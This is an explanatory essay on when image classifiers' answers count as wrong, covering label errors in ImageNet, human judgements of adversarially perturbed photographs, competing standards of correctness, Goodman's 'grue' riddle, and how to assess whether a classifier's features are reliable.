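Labels are least reliable for the pictures that classifiers most often get wrong. Guo took 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 pictures that all of them got wrong. According to annotations by Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object.

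This matters for test sets built from classifiers' failures. About 32% of the ImageNet pictures in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have no correct label. ImageNet-A seems to have avoided the problem. Its error rate, based on one person's new labels, is 10%, about the same as ImageNet's.

Vasudevan and colleagues also compared their network with the best of the people who had labelled 1,000 of the pictures in an earlier study. The person scored 97.4% and the network 97.8%. The person did better on objects (99.0% against 98.1%), but the network did better on animals and other organisms (97.4% against 95.4%). An ordinary person's judgement is therefore a good standard for recognising objects such as hammers, but a poor one for telling terrier breeds apart.

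### Labels that record disagreement

A single label doesn't show how many people would have answered differently. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019, records about 50 people's answers for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. Guo reports that the most common answer differs from the official label for only 0.8% of the pictures. But CIFAR-10's classes are much easier to tell apart than 24 breeds of terrier.

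The votes can replace the single label in the loss. If a share q of the people chose each label and the classifier gives it probability p, the penalty becomes −Σ q ln p. Suppose 30 of 50 people see a cat in a blurred picture and 20 see a dog. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.99 gets 1.85. With the single label "cat", the penalties would be 0.51 and 0.01, so the overconfident classifier would do better.

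A distribution of votes is useful when a picture is ambiguous, but less useful when the picture has a definite answer that most people don't know. If 40 of 50 people took a sidewinder for a horned viper, a classifier scored against their votes would do better by making the same mistake.

Estimating precisely how people's labels are divided for an image also takes many answers. If the true share for one label is 60%, an estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of about seven percentage points. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a collection of computer-generated digits that are meant to be ambiguous, with 116,715 answers from 246 people across 19,943 pictures. That is about six answers per picture, which raises the standard error to about 20 points.

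### Do people avoid the cues that mislead classifiers?

Human labels can show that a classifier has followed a misleading cue only if people didn't follow the same cue. People mostly don't seem to rely on texture, since they overwhelmingly chose the shape in the cue-conflict experiment. Backgrounds are less clear-cut. Vasudevan and colleagues' reviewers accepted "taxi" for a yellow car that had no other sign of being a taxi. They identified the city from a bridge in the background, then searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model and style of number plate. The reviewers were careful, but their label depends partly on the background.

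The labels are not fully independent of classifiers either. Networks suggested candidate labels in all four audits, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may influence annotators. On difficult pictures where their annotators had disagreed with GPT-4o, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time, though the model may have been right in those cases.

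Of the cues a classifier uses, people seem least likely to use adversarial perturbations. Several experiments have tested this with two kinds of picture.

### Guessing a classifier's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people strange synthetic pictures that a network had classified as familiar objects. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these pictures. Each picture came with the network's label and a label taken at random from another picture, and people guessed which one the network had chosen. Most people chose the network's label for 45 of the 48 pictures, and 98% of people picked the network's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a reliable guide to how a network will classify even pictures designed to fool it.

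These percentages show how widespread the agreement was, but not how strong. A person who agreed with the network 55% of the time could count towards the 98% just as much as one who agreed 95% of the time. People also had to predict a network's answer, which they could do without seeing the object in the image. For example, someone choosing between "basketball" and "penguin" for an orange pattern can guess correctly from the colour.

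Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, make this objection and support it with a reanalysis and five new experiments. They found that agreement was weak and varied greatly across people and pictures. It depended on which pictures the researchers selected and which labels they offered, and it fell almost to chance once the experiments controlled for these choices. The original result therefore shows that people can often find a clue to the network's answer when the alternative is a random label, but it is weak evidence that people and networks see the same things in these pictures.

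### Perturbed photographs

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary photographs instead. The researchers computed perturbations that made ten networks mistake cats for dogs, broccoli for cabbage, or spiders for snakes, and the reverse. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, enough for people to notice. Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by noise patterns, and chose between the two classes. The researchers had removed pictures with large lawns from the cat and dog set, because nearly all of those pictures showed dogs.

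Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. Flipping it keeps the amount and kind of noise the same, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the object.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results from what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people, pairs of classes and size of perturbation. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the perturbed pictures than with the controls. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66), which is fairly large by the usual conventions, but people still gave the same answer in most trials.

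Veerabadran and colleagues raise three objections to this design. With only two possible answers, a cat picture that looks less like a cat will produce more "dog" answers even if nobody sees a dog. The perturbations were also larger than those researchers normally use against networks. Finally, a perturbation might cover important parts of the animal, such as its face, while the upside-down version covers something else. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls, so brief viewing cannot explain the whole difference. The researchers think covered details may explain some of the difference.

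Their later experiments avoid most of these problems. People could look at two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they liked before choosing the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. The largest perturbations changed each pixel value by 16 of 255 levels, and the smallest by 2. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices departed from 50%, in percentage points.

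| Versions of the photograph | People | Bias towards the networks' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, made more or less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 3 to 5 |
| Another object, with a perturbation towards "cat" or the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object, with perturbations towards two different classes | 389 | 5 to 7 |

The bias appeared for every class tested and grew with the size of the perturbation. In the last experiment, both versions of the image were perturbed towards some class, and people's choices still leaned in the predicted direction. Extra noise or general damage to the object cannot easily explain that result. It fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that ordinary perturbations contain patterns that really are correlated with the target class.

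But the bias is small. A person who noticed a hint in 12% of the trials and guessed in the rest would choose the networks' answer 56% of the time. People also have little besides the perturbation to go on, because both pictures show the same object. If that object is a truck, they can choose the more cat-like picture without seeing a cat. The same perturbation that shifts their choices by a few percentage points can make a network confidently label the truck "cat". Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that the original object determines people's answers under normal viewing.

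A perturbation changes people's judgement of a picture if they give the perturbed version a different label even with no time limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) claims that changes of at most 8 levels sometimes do this when the attack targets a network whose responses to images are unusually close to people's. In one example, people overwhelmingly labelled a perturbed picture of a house as a road, as did the network. This evidence is much weaker than that from the experiments with hundreds of participants, because the note gives a few examples rather than a rate.

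If the claim holds up, it affects how researchers count errors. Like most researchers in this field, Elsayed and colleagues give a perturbed picture the label of the original, assuming that a small change cannot alter the true class. This assumption is reasonable for most perturbations, but if people also see a road in the perturbed picture, the label "house" no longer records a human judgement of that picture.

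## When does a classifier's answer count as wrong?

If people see a road in a perturbed photograph of a house, a classifier that answers "road" agrees with the people but not with what was in front of the camera. Whether the answer is an error depends on the standard. Researchers and users apply at least five, often without saying which one they mean:

1. The dataset's label: does the answer match the record?
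2. What people say: would people give the same answer on seeing the picture?
3. The fact: is the answer true of the thing photographed?
4. The designer's concept: does the picture show what the designer meant by the label?
5. The user's purpose: does the answer help the person who acts on it?

For an ordinary photograph of a spaniel, "dog" meets all five standards and "teapot" meets none.

What a designer wants a label to cover can differ from what the image actually shows. Someone who builds a program to keep animals off a runway may want "dog" to cover foxes as well. The designer's concept can also differ from what the program has learned. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, gives the example of a program built to check whether a photo shows a bird. It may seem to work, but specially prepared pictures that look ordinary to people reveal that it does something else.

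### Six answers, five standards

The table applies the standards to six answers, on the assumption that the datasets' labels are accurate and the perturbed dog keeps the original photograph's label. The last row is about a detector of AI-generated images that gives the right answer until someone saves the picture as a JPEG.

| Answer | Dataset's label | What people say | Fact | Designer's concept | User's purpose |
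|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curly-coated cat called a dog | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Usually wrong |
| Cat with elephant skin called an elephant | No single label | Wrong | No such animal | Unclear | Depends on the use |
| Perturbed dog called a cat | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Correct diagnosis read from a hospital mark | Right | Right if doctors can see the disease | Right | Right, but not for the intended reason | Little help |
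| Correct sex read from a retina | Right | No dependable answer | Right | Right | Depends on the use |
| Generated picture called natural after compression | Wrong | No dependable answer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A classifier's answer can be wrong even when its probability is accurate. Labeling the curly-coated cat "dog" is an error by nearly every standard, but the classifier's probability of 93.5% was accurate for pictures with that combination of cues. The mistake also wouldn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether there is a pet on the lawn.

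All five standards agree that "cat" is the wrong answer for the perturbed dog, but only if the dog's recorded label is "dog". When Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on perturbed pictures, they changed the label to "cat", so by that record "cat" was the correct answer for the same picture.

The diagnosis read from a hospital mark is true and matches the record. But suppose the classifier answers "pneumonia" for every patient at one hospital. A doctor there already knows which hospital it is, so the answer adds no information and can't help the doctor decide which of two patients on the same ward needs treatment.

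A classifier's answer about a retinal image can only be checked against the patient's record, because people's judgement is no use as a standard. Anyone who insisted on human judgement would have to reject correct answers or leave them unscored.

A single correct answer may not reveal that a classifier is using a poor rule. Before compression, the detector correctly labelled the generated picture "generated", but partly because the file was not a JPEG. After JPEG compression, the same rule led it to label the picture "natural", which exposed the flaw.

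### "There is no right or wrong answer"

The cat with elephant skin differs from the other five cases because there is no real animal to check the answer against. Geirhos and colleagues accepted this in their instructions, which asked people to click on the category they saw and told them, "There is no right or wrong answer".

The researchers applied the same reasoning to payment. In experiments on pictures with a clear answer, participants could earn a bonus of up to five euros for accuracy. In the cue-conflict experiments, they received a flat rate or course credit, since there was no accuracy to reward. But just before seeing the conflict pictures, they had all practised on 320 ordinary photographs, where a wrong answer triggered a low beep and the correct category was shown.

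The scoring was less neutral than the instructions. An answer counted as correct if it matched either the shape or the texture, and incorrect if it matched neither, so "elephant" was correct. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, with 26.4% and "black swan" with 9.6%. None of these top three answers was a kind of cat, but only the lemur and the swan would have counted as mistakes.

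The experiment therefore measured a difference in preference between people and networks. That difference counts as error only if the network ought to answer as people do. This is a reasonable standard for a photo album that people will search by typing "cat", but it would be a poor one for a program that matches upholstery fabrics, because its users are searching by surface.

People's preference for shape also seems to be partly a habit that they can't switch off. In a control experiment, ten people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category. They still showed a substantial bias towards shape, and their median response time was 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 under neutral instructions. Ten others, who were told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly as people had under neutral instructions. People's answers about an odd picture are therefore evidence of how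 human vision works, but not necessarily considered judgements about which label is correct.

### Doing what the training rewards

Ilyas and colleagues offer a general argument against treating unexpected answers as malfunctions. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including features people cannot see. A classifier that uses such features is therefore doing what its developers trained it to do. Its label changes when an attacker reverses one of these features, just as it would if the attacker could replace a dog's ears with a cat's. On this view, people are surprised because they expected the classifier to use the same features they do, although the training didn't require it to.

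Whether an attacker's change to an image counts as "small" depends on how people choose to measure it. Researchers often limit the total length of the perturbation, but they could instead compare it with how much the data vary in that direction. Suppose that pictures of dogs vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the first direction and two standard deviations in the second. Measured by length, both changes are equally small, but the output of a classifier that has learned the variation in the data will change a lot in the second case and hardly at all in the first.

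Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in their simple case of two bell-shaped distributions with a fixed total variance, an attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. The two ways of measuring a change then agree except for a constant factor. The researchers attribute the vulnerability in this example to the mismatch between the two measures. Ilyas described the wider lesson to Communications of the ACM as "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

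If a classifier relies partly on patterns that people can't make sense of, an explanation that mentions only ears and fur leaves out part of the basis for the label. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want explanations that are both understandable and faithful would have to train the classifier to use features people understand, because better analysis of a finished classifier would not be enough.

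Ilyas and colleagues still describe the answers to perturbed pictures as erroneous, and a perturbed picture of a dog does show a dog. They dispute only where the fault lies. If they are right, it lies in an objective that rewards every predictive feature, not in a classifier that failed to meet the objective.

Even this milder conclusion doesn't cover every perturbation. Nakkiran's attacks, for example, exploited quirks of a single network. A network that changes its answer because of such a quirk isn't following a predictive feature of the data, so we can't defend the answer by saying that the network did what the training rewards. That defence is much stronger for the curly-coated cat and the hospital mark, where the feature did predict the label in the training pictures.

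### A label names a kind of thing

One reply to Ilyas and colleagues is that "dog" means a kind of animal, not whatever tends to go with the label in a collection of photographs. A shorn dog or a dog on a sofa is still a dog, so a classifier that calls it a cat is wrong, however well it did on the test.

The definitions used by Ilyas and colleagues also require a true label whose value doesn't depend on the feature, because they measure a feature's usefulness by its agreement with that label. A feature can be stronger or weaker evidence for the label, but it can't make the label true.

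The meaning of a label is a good reason to call an individual answer wrong, but a weaker reason to blame the classifier, because the training pictures and their labels don't include that meaning. An ImageNet classifier returns a position in a list of 1,000 numbers, and people attach "tabby cat" to one position and "Indian elephant" to another. If someone shuffled the names, almost all of the classifier's answers would be wrong, even though its weights were the same.

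*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that, on demanding theories of representation, ordinary scientific practice does not make a neural network represent its target. These theories require researchers to interpret the network's parts, which they usually don't do. The paper proposes that design choices based on scientific theory can partly make up for the missing interpretation. An image classifier is slightly better off because users can interpret its answer using its list of labels. But nobody has assigned a meaning to most of its internal features, so it is hard to say whether one of them is mistaken or merely measures something people have no word for.

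In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) distinguishes what a thing looks like from what it is. People can say that a wooden decoy looks like a duck while denying that it is one. Buckner reports Zhou and Firestone's suggestion that networks judge visual similarity much as people do but have no way to make this distinction. Buckner adds that developers neither built the distinction into the networks nor trained them on it.

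That could explain some strange answers. A person who sees the cat with elephant skin can describe it as a cat that looks like an elephant on the surface. A classifier has to return one label from its list, and no label means "looks like an elephant", so the answer format is partly responsible. But this explanation is plausible, not established. It rests on an experiment in which people guessed a network's labels, and later work found only weak agreement between the guesses and the labels. It also does little to explain the perturbed dog, which doesn't look like a cat to people.

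### Goodman's "grue"

Another reply is that many rules fit the training pictures, so "what the developers trained it to do" is not a definite thing. Ten yes-or-no cues can combine in 1,024 ways. Suppose a training set contains 100 of these combinations, each always with the same label. A rule that fits all 100 can give either of two labels to each of the other 924, so there are 2⁹²⁴ such rules, a number with 279 digits. A random test set from the same collection will contain mostly the same 100 combinations, so it will do little to narrow down the rules.

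The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a version of this problem that more data cannot remove, which he called the new riddle of induction. He defined "grue" as green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined was green and, because t has not arrived, also grue. The same observations therefore seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though the second implies that emeralds will be blue after t. Everybody expects them to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

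Goodman pointed out that we can't reject "grue" just for being an artificial word with a date in it, because which words seem that way depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" mean blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before t and bleen after, and would think "green" was the word with a date in it. As Buckner tells the story, Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying, which may be a historical accident.

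The same trick works with photographs. A picture is "dogue" if it was taken before 2030 and shows a dog, or was taken later and shows a cat. Every existing training picture labelled "dog" is also dogue. A more realistic rule of the same type is "has a lawn", if all the dogs in the collection are on lawns. One photograph of a dog indoors is enough to show that the lawn rule differs from "dog", but no photograph taken before 2030 can show this for "dogue".

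This weakens Ilyas and colleagues' claim. If the data allow many rules, training did not require the classifier to use one that people find bizarre. In an example from their own paper, many classifiers separate two classes of points with perfect accuracy, and one of them is also perfectly robust. They say that training with any standard loss produces a fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. The fragility in this example therefore comes from a bias in the training method, and developers gain no accuracy by accepting it.

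Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point in the networks' favour, asking why a network should learn much else if textures are enough to solve the task.

Goodman's problem is therefore just as hard for anyone who thinks the human rule is privileged. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that people evolved to notice certain similarities because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. That gives people some reason to trust their sense of what is natural. A network's design and training method seem to play a similar role, since they make some rules much easier to learn than others, but nothing has selected them for agreeing with human categories.

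Buckner points out that Quine's defence is practical. It explains why features such as green are a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show that other features would fail. Quine himself expected mature sciences to drop the everyday notion of similarity bit by bit and keep whatever worked best. If a network found features that predict better than the familiar ones, Buckner thinks a follower of Quine should probably welcome them.

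Goodman's riddle mostly doesn't affect whether a single answer is wrong. A program that follows "dogue" will call cats dogs in 2031, and those answers will be false because "dog" already has a meaning. Goodman questioned which rule anyone is entitled to rely on before the failures appear.

### Noise, evidence and artefacts

A feature that predicts the label can come from the way the picture was produced or processed. Buckner calls such features artefacts and argues that they are a third possibility alongside random noise and real patterns in the world. His examples are lens flares and the Gibbs phenomenon, but he is mainly concerned that deep networks may create their own artefacts while processing a picture.

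The Gibbs phenomenon appears when someone builds a sharp edge out of smooth waves, as in the Fourier transform. Next to the edge, the sum of the waves overshoots by about 9% of the height of the jump, so a brightness that should go from 0 to 100 reaches about 109. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but no lower. A program could use the overshoot to locate edges accurately, since it occurs only beside them. Anyone who took it for real brightness would be wrong, because nothing in the scene is that bright.

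So an artefact can be predictive and still lead a classifier to a wrong answer. A lens flare is good evidence of a strong light near the edge of the frame, which may help a classifier recognise an outdoor scene. But the flare depends on the lens and would disappear with a better one. Likewise, the compression traces in GenImage and the tokens on chest X-rays carried real information about where each file came from, but the classifiers went wrong when a file's source no longer predicted its label.

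People can't tell by looking whether an invisible feature is an artefact, so Buckner calls for a systematic theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce. The theory would have to link each artefact to the designs and data that produce it, so that developers could predict when it will appear.

One weakness in Buckner's account is that he takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, although the formal definition does not depend on what people understand. A feature that responds to a small piece of a cat's whisker may be non-robust, but people can understand it, and it need not be an artefact.

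Rejecting every feature that people cannot see would also be a mistake. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to people. A patient's sex presumably leaves a similarly real trace in the retina.

Buckner's example is protein folding. A protein is a long chain whose parts affect one another in so many ways that scientists struggled to derive its folded shape from chemistry and physics. The network AlphaFold nevertheless won a competition to predict these shapes the first time it entered. Buckner asks readers to suppose that success in a field like this depends on features that people will never grasp. Laboratory measurements could still confirm that the predictions were right. But there might be no explanation that gives anyone a sense of understanding, which some philosophers consider essential to science.

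Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls this the "actually smart Hans" problem. The horse Clever Hans only read people's faces, whereas an "actually smart Hans" would be right because it had picked up something real that its audience could not follow. Boge argues that deep networks can develop internal structures that serve some of the functions of concepts in human reasoning, and that some of these structures may correspond to features that researchers don't recognise.

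The two kinds of Hans are hard to tell apart by test score. A network that uses features of the retina and one that uses a hospital token both give answers that match the record but that experts can't explain. Buckner's warning about artefacts and Boge's about unrecognised success are both reasonable, but neither provides a rule for deciding which applies to a new feature.

### Right answers on an unreliable basis

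Much of the disagreement is easier to handle if we judge a classifier's answer separately from the features it used to reach that answer. The answer is wrong if it is false of the thing photographed, or if it fails whatever other standard the user has chosen. The features are unreliable if using them would produce too many wrong answers in circumstances the user is likely to meet.

An answer can be right or wrong on a reliable or unreliable basis, and all four combinations occur. The correct diagnosis from a hospital mark and the wrong label of "natural" for a generated picture both have an unreliable basis. An experienced vet who examines an animal's whole body will still misidentify a few animals, and those are wrong answers on a reliable basis. In the invented example, fur texture gave the right label for 97% of the training pictures, so whether mislabeling the curly-coated cat is the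 same kind of mistake as the vet's depends on how many curly-coated cats the user will encounter.

The criteria for spurious correlations that Bell and Wang found in the literature mostly concern what a classifier bases its answer on, and they can conflict. A person would not judge sex from an image of the retina, but a classifier that does so may well work on new data. Classifiers can identify a patient's race from an X-ray at several hospitals, but this could be harmful if it affected the diagnosis.

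A classifier has a reliable basis for its answer only if the answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the background, the camera or the file format. The answer must also change when the thing being classified changes. Without this second requirement, a program that always answered "dog" would count as perfectly reliable.

No basis can survive every change. An animal's outline is useless in the dark and unhelpful in thick fog, and people fail under those conditions too. A developer therefore has to say which circumstances count. If S is the set of circumstances that a user expects to meet, one cautious measure of reliability is the lowest accuracy in any of them:

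min_{s ∈ S} P(answer is right | s).

Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and a mark on each image shows which scanner took it. In this invented example, reading the mark gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients at this hospital but only 50% at a second one, which uses the portable scanner for everyone. Looking at the lungs gives the right diagnosis for 85% at both. The mark is the better basis if S contains only the first hospital, but if S contains both, the mark scores 50%, its accuracy at the second hospital, and the lungs score 85%. The first hospital might also buy new scanners next year, which would add a new circumstance to S within the same hospital.

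Whether S should include deliberate attacks depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack. Nobody gains much by making a family's photo album label a dog as a cat, but someone may have a reason to attack a system that reads road signs. Buckner describes stickers that led a recognition system to classify a stop sign as a yield sign. That answer is wrong by all five standards. Even if such stickers are rare in the training pictures, a designer of self-driving cars cannot dismiss the error, because a vandal can put them on any sign.

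Li and colleagues require a real feature to stay useful when the learning method changes. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training pictures so that it predicts a label such as "dog". Such a pattern helps a network classify pictures, but few people would call it a real feature of dogs.

Comparing networks with different designs and training methods can help identify artefacts that one method creates, because a pattern they all find is less likely to be a quirk of one network. This test is less helpful with artefacts in the pictures themselves. Every network can find a metal token on an X-ray, so the token could pass the test even if it doesn't predict the correct label at another hospital. A feature can also fail the test and still be reliable for a user who has one finished classifier and will never retrain it by another method.

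New pictures from other sources are a better test of the token, and a computed perturbation is a better test of a fragile pattern. But each test covers only the change that someone thought of making, and Goodman's riddle applies to the results. A feature that has passed every test so far may hold up in new cases, like "green", or fail in them, like "grue".

Knowing where a feature comes from helps a developer predict when it will mislead. Pneumonia does not affect the shape of a hospital's token, so a developer can predict that the token will mislead at a hospital with different tokens before testing any pictures from there. Whiskers do not depend on the camera, so they should remain good evidence of a cat when the camera changes. If a classifier predicts a patient's sex from a picture of the retina and nobody can identify the feature it uses, the developer can rely only on test results,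 which cover only the cameras and patients in the tests.
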